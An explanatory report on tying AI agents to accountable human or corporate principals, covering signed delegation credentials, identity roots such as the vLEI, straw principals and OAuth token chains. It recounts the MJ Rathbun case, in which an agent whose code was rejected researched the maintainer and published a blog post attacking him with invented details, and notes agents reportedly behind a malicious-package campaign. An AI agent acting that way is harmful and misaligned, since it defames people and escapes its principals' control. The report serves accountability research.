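# Binding AI agent identities to accountable human or corporate principals

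## What it means to bind an AI agent to a principal

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as buying goods, posting text or calling other online services, with little supervision. Binding an agent to a principal means creating a link that outsiders can verify between the agent and the person or legal entity it acts for. In most proposals, the agent holds a secret cryptographic key, and a signed document connects that key to the principal. AI agents have no legal standing, so nobody can sue or fine them. Binding is meant to give anyone seeking redress for an agent's actions a person or company to pursue.

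### The MJ Rathbun case

An AI agent using the name MJ Rathbun proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing graphs. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the request because the project accepts new code only from a human who can show that they understand it. Shambaugh recounts in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026) that the agent then searched the web for information about him and, on 11 February 2026, published a blog post that accused him of prejudice and insecurity and presented some invented details as fact.

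The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets people give an agent a personality and leave it working on their own computers. Hundreds of thousands of machines already had the software, so no company could switch the agent off. Shambaugh found from GitHub's activity data that the agent had worked day and night for 59 hours and had published the attack about eight hours in. The data did not show whose agent it was.

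According to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, someone came forward anonymously in mid-February as the agent's operator. This person described the agent as a social experiment that ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, and said they switched between models from several providers so that no one company could see everything it did. The operator denied having ordered the attack or read it beforehand, and did not explain why the agent kept running for six days afterwards. Outsiders cannot check any of this. Shambaugh put the odds at 75% that the agent wrote the post without instruction, 20% that the operator directed or approved it, and 5% that a human was pretending to be an AI. Blame would differ a good deal between these cases, and the anonymous operator holds the logs that might show which is true.

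The operator was still unnamed on 9 March, when Weiss interviewed Shambaugh for *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution*. Shambaugh said the only way he could see to identify the operator was to subpoena GitHub for an email address, subpoena Google for whatever was behind that address, and hope it led to someone. He said there was "no infrastructure here to tie these actions to an identity". He also told Weiss that he did not consider the post libellous, so a lawsuit might have failed even with a named defendant. The case may not show legal injury, but it does show the lack of a reliable trail from an agent to its operator, and the AI Incident Database's *MJ Rathbun* page describes both the operator and the underlying model as unidentified.

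### Why agents are harder to trace than people

Investigators find people through things that stay with them, such as a face, a fingerprint, an address or a work history. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) compare human and AI identity in *AI Identity* and find that AI has no counterpart for most of these. An agent consists of model weights (the numbers a model learned in training), a written configuration and some credentials, and whoever controls these files can copy or change them. Thousands of copies of one configuration can run at once. A copy may last only as long as its task, which can be minutes, and by default it keeps no memory between sessions, so there may be nothing left to examine.

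An agent's behaviour is a poor way to identify it. Thousands of unrelated people can run agents on the same weights, and the same agent can respond differently to identical inputs. Operators can also change an agent's model, as MJ Rathbun's did. OpenClaw's default personality file includes text inviting the agent to rewrite the file, so a configuration recorded one day may not match the agent that acts the next.

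Another question is what an identifier should refer to. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) chose the instance, defined as one user together with one history of interaction, which is roughly a single chat session. The paper compares the identifier to an aircraft's tail number, which picks out one particular Boeing 747 and leads to that plane's maintenance and incident records. Instances are far more numerous than aeroplanes, though, and under this definition even asking a chatbot to regenerate its reply creates a new one. Engineers had still not settled the question in late 2026. *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) reports that participants at a meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, were debating whether existing identifiers pick out a piece of software or one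 running copy of it.

An agent's short lifespan matters less when the agent is linked to a principal. If ten thousand copies all trace back to one person, that person is still there after the copies are gone.

### The parties, and what each needs to know

Suppose Ana asks an agent to book her a flight for no more than €400. Ana is the principal. The operator is the travel company that runs the agent for her through its app, and the developer is the AI company that trained the underlying model. The airline is the relying party because it has to decide whether to accept the booking. Ana's bank checked her passport when she opened her account, so it can act as an issuer by signing a statement that confirms who she is.

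One party may fill several of these roles. Whoever owned MJ Rathbun seems to have been both principal and operator. If Ana were booking for her employer, the employer would be the principal. Where the agent runs also matters, because a travel company has customer records that a court can demand, while a person who runs an agent on a home computer leaves no such records with anyone.

The airline must check three separate things. Authentication establishes who or what is making the request. Authorisation establishes what the requester may do, which here is to buy one ticket within a price limit. In delegation, Ana passes some of her own authority to the agent, which has no authority otherwise. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, want a relying party to be able to verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific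 human user, and that it has permission for the requested action.

Lending the agent a password or a card number achieves none of this, because the airline then cannot tell the agent from Ana. In a medical example from South and colleagues, a physician's agent logs in to a patient portal with the physician's ordinary credentials. The portal gives it access to every record, including a video assessment that the text-only agent cannot process. The agent produces a diagnosis from the text alone, with a routine caveat that the physician overlooks. If the login had identified the agent and its limits, the portal could have asked for a human to review the video.

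Either authentication or authorisation can also occur without the other. Flanagan points out that knowing which software sent a request reveals very little about whether the service should grant it. Conversely, a service can confirm that an agent has authority without learning who conferred it, just as a cinema usher checks a ticket without asking for a name.

### What signatures and credentials prove

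The tools for all this are older than AI agents. In public-key cryptography, software generates two mathematically related numbers. The owner keeps the private key secret and hands out the public key freely, since nobody can feasibly compute the private key from it. To sign a message, the owner's software combines the message with the private key and produces a short string, the signature. Anyone with the public key can then run a check:

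- Sign(private key, message) → signature
- Verify(public key, message, signature) → valid or invalid

If anyone alters a single character of the message, the check fails. A valid result means that someone with access to the private key signed exactly this message. To stop an attacker from resending an old signed message, the relying party can supply a new random number and require the agent to include it in what it signs.

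A verifiable credential is a claim about a subject that the issuer has digitally signed, usually with an expiry date. Anyone who has the issuer's public key can check the credential without contacting the issuer. Some credentials also allow selective disclosure, so a holder can prove she is over 18 without revealing her date of birth.

Ana's booking could then work as follows.

1. The bank signs a credential containing the claim that public key A belongs to Ana, whose passport it has checked.
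2. Ana uses the private half of A to sign a delegation credential: the agent holding public key B may buy one flight, for at most €400, before Friday.
3. The agent uses the private half of B to sign the booking request, including the airline's random number.

The airline verifies three signatures, which link the booking to key B, key B to key A, and key A to the bank's verified record of Ana. That record is the root identity, where the chain ends. South and colleagues build a comparable chain from the existing protocols that let people sign in to one website with an account from another.

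A signature proves possession of a key, but a software agent's key is a file that can be leaked or copied. Otsuka and colleagues conclude that nobody can enforce the uniqueness of an agent instance without tying it to hardware, such as a chip that signs messages but never releases the key. Chan and colleagues list three attacks on an agent's ID: changing it in transit, forging one in a reputable issuer's name, and attaching a genuine ID to a different agent. Encrypted connections protect against tampering and the issuer's signature against forgery. Misuse of a genuine ID is harder to stop because the ID itself passes every check, so the relying party also needs proof that it belongs to the agent at the other end of the connection. Even then, the party has to trust that the issuer checked identities carefully, because a valid signature doesn't show that it did.

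Someone can prove control of an agent without proving who they are, as Shambaugh's search for MJ Rathbun's operator showed. He asked anyone claiming to be the operator to send him a unique code and then post the same code from one of the agent's accounts, which they could do anonymously. This is an informal version of the random-number check. The person who eventually came forward demonstrated control of the agent's blog by publishing on it, but remained anonymous.

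### From action to agent, and from agent to principal

*Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) defines accountability for agents as a reliable path from an action to a definite legal principal that can be followed only through due process. One link in the path connects the action to the agent that performed it, and the other connects that agent to its principal. A legal proceeding combines the two links.

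The MJ Rathbun case shows what happens when the link from agent to principal is missing. The post was clearly traceable to the agent, which had its own accounts, described itself as an AI and left a public log. Shambaugh could follow its activity hour by hour but had nobody to hold responsible. The problem can also arise when a large company runs the agent. In May 2026 a campaign flooded RubyGems, a repository of code for the Ruby programming language, with malicious packages. Johnson (2026), in *Researchers say OpenAI agents were behind May hacking campaign targeting RubyGems*, reported in September that OpenAI had confirmed the agents were its own. OpenAI is not hard to find or sue, but the victims of such a campaign first have to learn that it is the company to sue.

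If a company runs twenty agents on one shared access key and one of them deletes a customer's files, the key identifies only the company. The company cannot tell which agent did it, whether that agent exceeded its instructions, or whether a thief had the key, and it cannot cancel one agent's access without cutting off the other nineteen. It may also deny that any of its agents was involved. Shared keys are common. Otsuka and colleagues cite an analysis in which 45.6% of organisations ran agents on shared keys and only 21.9% gave agents identities of their own. *When an AI agent acts on its own, who answers for it?* (Stojan, 2026) reports that 26% of the 300 business leaders surveyed by the security company Arkose Labs in February 2026 were very confident that they could prove an agent had caused an incident.

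*Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) turns the same pair of links into rules for organisations. Every agent must have a unique, persistent identifier and a designated human owner who bears "genuine accountability". The word "genuine" matters because a company can easily register someone as an owner without giving them any real control.

The paper considers three alternatives to attribution and rejects each as insufficient for legal redress. Continuous monitoring can show what an agent does without identifying whom to sue. A bad reputation warns future customers but doesn't help those already harmed. Preventive controls stop some harms, but victims of the others still need a defendant. The argument is sound for acts with legal consequences, such as fraud or breach of contract, which is the scope the paper sets. Shambaugh wanted the agent stopped as well as explained, and a working off-switch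 might have been more useful for stopping it than the name of its principal.

A completed path also doesn't settle who is to blame. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) compare binding to licence plates, which connect cars to people through a registry, but the registered keeper may not have been driving. With an agent, they note, responsibility could fall on the employee who used it, the managers who reviewed its actions and the corporation that employs them all. A further problem, raised by He and colleagues, is the straw principal, a real person whose verified identity covers for somebody else's agent, so that the path ends at the wrong person.

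Passers-by can read a car's licence plate, but they generally cannot look up the owner. Binding an agent to a principal can work the same way, with the principal's name withheld until an authority has grounds to ask for it. Cryptographers call this arrangement identity escrow, and China has adopted it for its national agent-identity system.

### Where the idea came from

Know-your-customer (KYC) rules have long required banks to identify their customers before opening accounts, so an investigator who traces a suspicious payment expects to find a person. Researchers proposed that companies renting out computing power for AI run similar checks on their customers before anyone applied the idea to agents.

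Chan and colleagues applied the idea to individual AI systems in June 2024. Their ID combined an identifier for the instance with any other useful information, such as safety certificates, past incidents or, in high-stakes settings, the identity of the user. They recommended limited experiments and suggested that financial services might slow down requests from systems without an ID, but said that such systems should still get access.

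In January 2025, Chan and colleagues isolated the part that concerns accountability and named it identity binding, the process of authenticating an identity and then linking it to an agent or its actions. The same month, South and colleagues described how a user could delegate limited authority to an agent. Researchers and companies such as Vouched, which sells KYC-style verification for software, then made proposals under the name "know your agent" (KYA). Under these proposals, a relying party would check the principal, as a bank does, and also what the agent is and what it is authorized to do.

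By mid-2026, He and colleagues were describing "no anonymous agents" as a baseline requirement in the industry. Several of them work for bodies that run China's system, which hides the principal from websites and merchants, so they have an interest in contrasting the two approaches. The vendors they cite mostly sell tools for managing agents inside a company, whereas most agents on the open web appear to be unverified. According to Stojan, Arkose Labs found in its report for the third quarter of 2026 that websites received no verified information about the agent's identity or its principal in 97.7% of the agent sessions it classed as legitimate. Arkose sells protection against bots and benefits from a high figure, but the figure would have to be very wrong for verified agents to be the norm.

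## Verifying the person or company behind the agent

A chain of signatures is only as reliable as the identity record at its end. In the flight booking, the chain ended at a bank that had looked at Ana's passport. Many services require much less evidence. A root identity's strength depends on what the issuer checked and how much time or money the applicant would have had to spend to give a false answer.

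### From an email address to a company register

An email address is the weakest root in common use. The issuer sends a code and the applicant types it back, which proves control of an inbox that anyone can open for free under any name. A social media account is similar, though an old account with a real history is harder to replace. Either can still lead to a person if the provider keeps phone numbers or login records and a court orders it to hand them over. Shambaugh described this route for finding MJ Rathbun's operator.

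A payment card is somewhat stronger evidence of identity because the bank that issued it has usually identified its customer. The merchant relies on that check without seeing the result. But thieves sell card numbers, some prepaid cards carry no name, and a successful payment shows that an account has money in it but not who is using it.

A government document with a face check ties the identity behind an agent to a physical person. The applicant photographs a passport or identity card and records a short video, and software compares the two faces and looks for signs that the camera is filming a live person. The 2017 edition of the *Digital Identity Guidelines*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines three levels for such checks. Level 1 requires no link to a real person. Level 2 requires evidence that the claimed identity exists and belongs to the applicant,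 and allows remote checks. Level 3 requires a trained operator to supervise the check, normally in person.

Companies can't be verified with a face scan. In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) point out that societies make companies "addressable" through legal registration, designated agents and physical headquarters. A claimant can use a register entry to confirm that a company exists and find out where to send a lawsuit. Registries differ in how much they reveal about the people involved, and many have recorded whatever names applicants gave them. Britain's Companies House began requiring directors and controlling owners to prove their identities only in November 2025.

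Register entries are also weak roots because anyone can copy a company's public number into an agent's credential, and the entry doesn't show whether the person presenting the number represents the company. The verifiable Legal Entity Identifier is meant to close this gap. Moltbook uses a root at the bottom of the scale.

### Moltbook: a social media account as the root

Moltbook, a Reddit-style forum meant only for AI agents, opened on 28 January 2026. Willison, a software blogger, recorded its joining instructions. The owner sent the agent a link to the site, the agent signed itself up and returned a "claim link", and the owner posted on X to verify ownership. *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (2026) gives typical wording for these posts, "I'm claiming my AI agent" followed by the names of the agent and the platform. After verification, Moltbook displayed the owner's X handle on the agent's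 profile.

The claim came after registration, and Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) found in *Form Without Function* that one unauthenticated web request was enough to create an agent. The security company Wiz discovered at the end of January that Moltbook had left its whole database open to the internet. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports 1.5 million registered agents and about 17,000 human owners, or roughly 88 agents per owner. The site did not limit how fast anyone could register more.

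Wiz concluded that the network consisted largely of humans operating fleets of bots, but the ratio is weak evidence for that. Zerhoudi and colleagues later counted 106,916 X handles linked to agents and found that 99.99% had exactly one agent each. Probably nobody had ever claimed most of the 1.5 million registered agents. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) fits this reading, since it describes the link to a human as optional and shows a homepage that later advertised more than 2.8 million agents.

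Limiting each handle to one agent does not limit each person to one agent, because somebody who wants fifty agents can open fifty X accounts. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, examined the accounts of 18,651 owners and found that 30.9% had no followers and 6.7% had handles of the kind X generates automatically. These figures show how little a visitor could learn from the handle, but they cannot show how many accounts existed only to claim an agent, since plenty of real people have no followers. Li also found that four accounts had produced 32% of all comments on the platform, with timing coordinated to less than a second.

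The leaked database also contained the secret keys of every registered agent, so anyone who found it could post as any of them. Until Moltbook secured the database, readers could not tell from a correct handle on a profile whether the owner's agent had written the posts beneath it.

Even a genuine handle can stop leading to an agent's owner. *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (2026) describes an attempt to invite Moltbook owners to a survey. The X handle was the only public link from agent to person. When the researchers looked up 1,494 handles on 10 August 2026, 213 (14%) had been suspended, renamed or deleted within about half a year. The researchers also searched websites listed on the profiles, but ended up with an email address for only 72 agents. A claimant with a court order could demand X's own records, but those might contain only another email address.

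### The vLEI: who checks whom

A Legal Entity Identifier (LEI) is a code that identifies a company, charity, public body or other organisation in a public database. Public authorities from more than 50 jurisdictions oversee the Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF), the Basel non-profit that manages the system. Banks use LEIs to track counterparties. Quoting an LEI proves nothing about who is quoting it, so GLEIF added a signed version, the verifiable LEI or vLEI. GLEIF's *verifiable LEI (vLEI) Ecosystem Governance Framework Glossary* (2026) describes a chain of trust that runs from GLEIF to qualified issuers, then to companies, then to the people who represent them.

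Suppose a manufacturer's chief financial officer wants an agent to move money between currencies. The manufacturer goes to an issuer that GLEIF has already assessed and reassesses every year. Before the contract is signed, the issuer's staff verify the identity and authority of the person signing for the manufacturer. This signatory then names the representatives who will handle the company's credentials. GLEIF's *Legal Entity vLEI Credential Framework* (2026) recommends at least three representatives where a company has enough suitable people. If there are two or more, at least two must sign before the company can use its credential, so one dishonest or careless representative cannot act alone.

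The issuer's staff must meet the representatives live, for example in a video call, and the rules forbid video filters and avatars. Each representative has to pass an identity check at NIST's level 2 or present a digital identity from an approved national scheme such as India's Aadhaar or Singapore's SingPass. During the meeting, the issuer sends a message unique to that session, and the representatives sign it with their private keys. This shows that the people in the meeting control the keys they will later use to sign for the company. Two members of the issuer's staff then sign the credential.

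GLEIF's *Legal Entity Official Organizational Role vLEI Credential Framework* (2026) sets out another round of checks for the finance chief's own credential. The manufacturer's representatives authorise the credential, and the issuer holds another live session with the officer. The issuer must also confirm the officer's name and position from an official source such as a business register. If the register doesn't list finance chiefs, the issuer can accept notarised articles, board minutes or a similar certificate, but not a page on the company's own website. If neither the register nor these documents can confirm the position, the officer can only get a credential for a functional role, which the company may define itself.

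At this point a stranger can verify that a particular key belongs to the finance chief of a particular company. The last step, from officer to agent, is still a proposal. GLEIF's *Agentic AI in Payments* (2026) proposes that the officer sign an "Agent Mandate Credential" stating what the agent may do, up to what amount, with which counterparties and until when. The agent's identifier would be created under the officer's own, so the two would be linked from the start. When the agent ordered a currency transfer, it would send the payment company the whole chain, from the LEI through the officer's role to the mandate. The payment company would check the signatures, confirm that nobody had cancelled the mandate, and compare the transfer with the mandate's limits.

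GLEIF has not yet defined the fields of this credential, and payment companies have no standard interface for checking it. GLEIF describes a related system, Agent-Anchor, as "a prototype, not a deployed product". Hood's draft, submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, proposes another way to carry vLEI credentials from a company through its officers to an agent. The vLEI is currently well specified only as far as human officers.

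GLEIF states in its rules that a valid vLEI does not mean the company is honest, safe to do business with or compliant with the law, though the company is responsible if its own representatives misuse its credentials. Private individuals cannot get an LEI unless they act in a business capacity, so Ana could not use one for her holiday. In a company with a single employee, that person fills every role on the company's side and one signature is enough. The issuer is then the only party that checks independently, which matters when the company exists to hide somebody.

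### One check, any number of agents

Ana's bank had to check her passport only once. After that, she can use the same private key to sign delegation credentials for one agent or ten thousand, since each signature takes a computer a fraction of a second and the cryptography doesn't limit the number.

China's national system verifies a person once, through a face and liveness check with the Ministry of Public Security, and checks companies against the state's register of organisations. The person then registers each new agent's public key and accepts a credential for it without repeating the face check. He et al. defend the registration step as the moment at which a principal knowingly accepts responsibility for an agent. They also admit that anyone who gets through the face check once can bind as many agents as they like.

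Checking the person again for each agent would make a bought or stolen identity harder to use. Somebody who had sold the use of their identity would have to turn up for every check, and might ask for more money or change their mind. A thief would have to defeat the face check every time. But agents often run for only minutes, and companies start them in bulk. If each check took two minutes, a company that launched a thousand agents a day would need more than 33 hours of face checks daily. Honest users would have to do nearly all of these checks, and would probably start running many tasks through one long-lived agent, which would make its actions harder to tell apart.

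An issuer could compromise between the two by requiring a new face check after every hundred agents, for example, or before an agent receives authority to spend large sums. The first rule works only if someone counts the agents. China's registry can do this because every agent's key passes through it. Ana's bank cannot, because she signs her agents' credentials herself and doesn't have to tell the bank about them. The same is true of the proposed Agent Mandate Credential, which the officer signs. Counting therefore requires a central register of agents, which reduces privacy.

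A limit per root also would not necessarily be a limit per person. Someone with accounts at three banks may have three roots, and a relying party that sees only "verified by a bank" cannot tell that they belong to the same person.

### Straw principals

Even a careful identity check can lead to a straw principal, a person who covers for someone else's agents. He and colleagues distinguish people whom an instigator recruits, pays or coerces from people whose identities the instigator steals. A face check is designed to catch only identity theft. A recruited friend, a paid stranger and a frightened employee all pass because they present their own documents and their own faces.

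Employers have already hired remote workers who secretly let someone else do the job, and others who used stolen identities. Minh Phuong Ngoc Vong, a Maryland man, used his own face and documents to get software jobs at 13 American companies, then let people overseas do the work. The companies paid him more than $970,000. The US Justice Department prosecuted him, and in December 2025 a court sentenced him to 15 months in prison. In another case, North Korean workers used the stolen identities of 68 Americans to get jobs at more than 300 companies. Christina Chapman, an Arizona woman, kept the employers' laptops running in her home so that the workers seemed to be in the United States. The scheme brought in over $17 million, and a court sentenced Chapman in July 2025.

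These are criminal cases and do not show how common the practice is. Studies of account markets give a better idea of scale, though mostly for weak roots. For *Trafficking Fraudulent Accounts* (2013), Thomas, McCoy and colleagues spent ten months tracking 27 merchants who sold fake Twitter accounts, and bought accounts from them to see how they were made. A typical account cost between 2 and 10 cents. In the months when they were active, the merchants appeared to have registered 10–20% of all accounts Twitter later flagged for spam, and they earned between $127,000 and $459,000. At those prices, a thousand roots of the Moltbook type would have cost $20 to $100.

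Requiring a phone number raises the price of fake accounts, but sellers adapt. *Dialing Back Abuse on Phone Verified Accounts* (Thomas, Iatskiv and colleagues, 2014) found that merchants selling phone-verified Google accounts used free internet phone services to avoid paying for real numbers, and that market prices fell by 30–40%. Prices stayed low until Google penalised the phone carriers that the merchants abused most.

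The Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index, which University of Cambridge researchers launched in December 2025, tracks what sellers charge to verify a fake account by phone. In the year to July 2025, the average price was $0.08 for a Russian number, $0.10 for a British one, $0.26 for an American one, $3.24 for an Australian one and $4.93 for a Japanese one. The researchers attribute the higher prices in Australia and Japan partly to expensive SIM cards and to rules that require buyers to show identification. If that explanation is right, identity checks on SIM buyers raise the price of a fake account at least tenfold, although five dollars is still a small expense for anyone planning a profitable fraud.

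None of these studies priced an identity backed by a passport and a live face, which surely costs more. He and colleagues still expect a market for such identities, arguing that every real-name registration system has produced one. If each person is verified only once, a buyer could spread the price of one identity over many agents. For example, if someone charges $500 to lend their identity and there is no cap on agents per person, a thousand agents would cost 50 cents each. How well such prices deter misuse depends on how much the agents can earn before someone stops them.

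Tracing an agent to a straw owner can still help an investigation if that person rented out their identity, since they may know who paid them and can be questioned or prosecuted. Someone whose passport was stolen usually knows nothing, and now has to explain why a verified record lists them as the agent's owner.

### Companies that hide their owners

A company can also serve as a straw, and is in some ways more convenient than a person because it can't be jailed and its owner can discard it. Leibo and colleagues note that maritime law lets a court arrest a ship itself, partly because the ship's owner may be hidden behind a string of shell companies, which have little or no business of their own, in a country that won't cooperate. Most shell companies are legal, and many people buy them from formation agents, firms that set up companies for clients and in most countries are supposed to identify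 the person who will really own them.

In a field experiment published as *Global Shell Games* (2014), Findley, Nielson and Sharman tested whether company formation agents verify their clients' identities. Posing as consultants, they sent more than 7,400 emails to over 3,700 agents in 182 countries, asking for help in setting up a company confidentially. They randomly varied the emails so that some appeared to come from a low-risk country, some appeared to come from a country known for corruption, and some suggested a link to terrorism. Others mentioned the international rules on identifying clients or offered extra money for confidentiality. The researchers then recorded whether the agents who replied asked for certified identity documents, as those rules require.

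In 48% of replies, formation agents did not ask for proper identification, and in 22% they did not ask for any identity document. Formation agents in tax havens followed the rules more often than those in rich countries such as the United States and Britain. Telling formation agents about the rules made them no more likely to comply. Offering a premium to ignore the rules sharply reduced requests for certified documents. Formation agents were less likely to answer the most suspicious emails, but many who did answer still did not check the sender's identity.

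The experiment is more than a decade old, and it measured only first replies. Some of the formation agents who asked for no identification might have wanted a passport before they completed the paperwork. Even so, a buyer needs only one willing formation agent, and the experiment found such agents using only email.

A shell bought this way is a problem for agent binding because it is a real company, with a register entry, and can apply for an LEI. Its owner can hire a nominee, someone who is director on paper and follows instructions. The nominee can join the video call without a filter, show a genuine passport and sign the issuer's message. The vLEI then correctly proves that this director may act for this company. To find out who instructs the director, an investigator needs to identify the beneficial owner, the human who ultimately owns or controls the company.

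The United States nearly had a full register of the people who own or control companies. The Corporate Transparency Act, in force from January 2024, required most small companies to report anyone who owned at least a quarter of the company or exercised substantial control over it. The Treasury expected about 32 million existing companies to file. In March 2025 it issued an interim rule that exempted every company formed in the United States. Only foreign companies registered to do business there still had to report, and even they did not have to report American owners. An appeals court upheld the Act as constitutional in December 2025, so the obstacle is the Treasury's rule. Under that rule, an American can form a US company to be accountable for AI agents without telling the federal government who owns it.

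The European Union kept its registers of company owners but closed them to the general public after the Court of Justice ruled in November 2022 that open access intruded too far on owners' privacy. A 2024 directive gives access to authorities, to banks and other firms with anti-money-laundering duties, and to people who can show a legitimate interest. It gave member states until July 2026 to put the access rules into law. Journalists and campaign groups qualify under the last category, and so can someone about to do business with a company who wants to rule out a link to money laundering. The registry has up to 12 working days to answer such a request. An agent can place an order, receive the goods and disappear in far less time, so a merchant can usually look for the owner only afterwards.

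## Delegation credentials and chains of sub-agents

After an issuer verifies a person or company, that principal must still state what the agent may do. The agent may then pass part of its authority to sub-agents, which are other agents it starts or hires for parts of the job. Each handover needs a delegation credential, a signed statement of what the recipient may do and for how long.

Suppose a firm wants an AI agent to buy its office supplies. Marta, the purchasing manager, lets the agent spend €5,000 in total and at most €1,000 on any one order. The agent starts a sub-agent to buy printer supplies and gives it a limit of €800 an order. A seller that has never dealt with the firm then receives an order from the sub-agent and has to decide whether the firm is accountable for the order.

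### Three tokens for one agent

South and colleagues build their delegation scheme from two protocols already used across the web. OAuth 2.0 lets a user give one online service limited access to another, so that a calendar app can, for example, read her itinerary from an airline. OpenID Connect adds identity to OAuth. An OpenID provider, such as Google, signs the user in and identifies her to other websites by issuing a token, a small signed file.

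Marta's firm could run its own provider or use an outside one. She signs in, registers the purchasing agent with the provider as her delegate, and issues the agent a delegation token. A company that supplies agents could register each one in the background when a customer creates it. The agent ends up with three tokens.

| Token | Who signs it | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| User ID token | The OpenID provider | Information about Marta, as in any ordinary login |
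| Agent-ID token | The paper names no signer; the agent's owner controls the keys | A unique identifier and, optionally, the agent's documentation, abilities, known limitations and links to other AI systems |
| Delegation token | Marta | Hashes of the other two tokens, the agent's limits, an expiry time or an address for checking cancellation, and optionally the agent's goal and an address for logs |

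A hash is a short fingerprint that software computes from a file, and changing any character in the file changes the hash. Because the delegation token contains hashes of the other two tokens, nobody can use it with a different user or agent.

If the purchasing agent places an order itself, the seller can check it in five steps.

1. Confirm with the provider that Marta's ID token is genuine and current.
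2. Check the agent-ID token, and have the agent prove that it holds the matching key.
3. Compute the hashes of both tokens and compare them with the ones in the delegation token.
4. Verify Marta's signature on the delegation token, and check that it has not expired and that nobody has cancelled it.
5. Compare the order with the limits.

South and colleagues want the user to sign the delegation token herself so that a relying party can see she knowingly granted the authority. But few purchasing managers keep a private key, so in practice software would probably sign for Marta after she logged in. The signature would then prove only that somebody using her account approved the agent.

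The scheme also inherits some drawbacks from OpenID Connect. Marta may have to sign in again for each service the agent uses, much as people do when they set up a new email program. The agent could skip this by presenting the delegation token directly, but the service would lose some assurance that the token is fresh. Because the provider handles every sign-in, it can see which services the agent visits.

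### The same chain with verifiable credentials

South and colleagues describe an alternative in which no central provider has to take part in the purchase. Marta signs the credential that names the agent's key and its limits, and the seller checks a chain of verifiable credentials like the one behind Ana's flight booking.

Selective disclosure is the main benefit. The seller could learn that the firm authorises orders of up to €1,000 without learning Marta's name. The firm could also conceal that it has €5,000 to spend, since the seller might quote a higher price if it knew.

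The main drawback of verifiable credentials is the extra development work. Developers already have well-tested OpenID Connect libraries for renewing tokens, cancelling them, and restricting each token to one recipient so that a dishonest seller cannot reuse it elsewhere. They would have to rebuild these functions for verifiable credentials, and some designs also require a blockchain lookup for each check. South and colleagues expect hybrids to be more practical. An ordinary login token could carry a verifiable credential inside it, so a seller with older software could use the token and ignore the credential.

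*Interoperable Architecture for Digital Identity Delegation for AI Agents with Blockchain Integration*, by Saavedra Martinez (2026), separates the two kinds of statement more strictly. A verifiable credential states facts about somebody, while a "delegation grant" transfers authority. The paper writes the whole check as one function:

Verify(C, π, Δ, P, S) → true or false

C is the set of credentials, π is the proof that the agent controls the right keys, and Δ is the ordered list of grants from the root to the agent. P is the relying party's policy, including which issuers it trusts, and S is recent information about cancellations. The function returns true only if every check passes. Two sellers can reach different results for the same agent if only one of them trusts the body that verified the firm.

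### Acting for Marta or as Marta

An agent that logs in with Marta's password or reuses her token impersonates her. With delegation, the seller's records show that an agent bought the toner on Marta's behalf. The seller can then set different rules for agents, and the firm can withdraw the agent's access without changing Marta's login.

OAuth's token exchange extension can record the difference. As Otsuka and colleagues explain, the agent sends both its own credential and Marta's token to the authorisation server (the service that issues access tokens). The server returns a new token with two fields. The "sub" (subject) field identifies Marta, and the "act" (actor) field identifies the agent. The exchange can also produce a token without an actor field, so a firm that uses token exchange may still be letting its agents impersonate people.

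One "act" field can contain another. After the purchasing agent hands over to the sub-agent, the token might read:

```
sub: Marta
act: printer-supplies sub-agent
     act: purchasing agent
```

The token lists the current actor first, with the earlier actor nested inside that entry. Under the token-exchange standard, services are to base access decisions only on the subject, the current actor and the token's other top-level contents, and to treat earlier actors as informational. The nested fields therefore give investigators a history but do not restrict the sub-agent. Investigators must also rely on the server for that history, because the purchasing agent does not sign the handover.

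OAuth is designed for the user to be present when she first grants access, though the access can continue after she goes offline. But the agent may need something the grant doesn't cover, such as a €1,200 printer, hours after Marta last looked at a screen. Another protocol, Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA), can send an approval request to her phone and issue the agent a token once she agrees. Otsuka and colleagues think CIBA cannot keep up with the number of requests agents make. It seems better suited to occasional exceptions like the printer.

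### Narrowing authority at each step

Let Sₙ be the set of all requests that the credential at step n permits. Attenuation requires that

Sₙ₊₁ ⊆ Sₙ

so everything the next agent may do is something the previous one could already do. In the example, S₁ contains orders for office supplies of up to €1,000, and S₂ contains orders for printer supplies of up to €800. A €900 order for toner belongs to S₁ but not to S₂. The purchasing agent could place it, but if the sub-agent tries, the seller should refuse. The rule carries over from step to step, so a tenth sub-agent down the chain still cannot place an order that Marta did not permit the first agent to place.

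A seller can enforce this by reading every credential in the chain. If the purchasing agent had carelessly or dishonestly given the sub-agent a limit of €1,200, the seller could reject the chain. It could also apply all the limits at once and allow only what every credential permits:

S₁ ∩ S₂ ∩ … ∩ Sₙ

The €1,200 limit would then gain the sub-agent nothing, because Marta's €1,000 limit would still apply.

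Some tokens make widening mathematically infeasible. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a survey of recent research, describe a system called CAPMAS that uses Macaroons, a kind of token to which any holder can add restrictions. The firm's server starts with a secret and computes a keyed hash H at each step:

- t₁ = H(secret, "at most €1,000 per order")
- t₂ = H(t₁, "at most €800 per order")

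The purchasing agent holds t₁ and passes on only t₂, along with the text of both restrictions. To remove the €800 limit, the sub-agent would need t₁, which it cannot feasibly compute from t₂. The firm's server can repeat both calculations because it knows the secret. An unfamiliar seller without the secret would have to ask that server, whereas anyone with the right public keys can check a chain of signatures.

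Many existing systems do neither. *Cross-Org Agent Delegation* (2026), an early draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), points out that often only the token issuer's policy stops a later step from exceeding the authority of an earlier one. The seller sees the final token and has to trust that the issuer compared it with the one before. That may be acceptable inside one company, but the draft is about agents that cross between organisations, which usually have no agreement covering the transaction.

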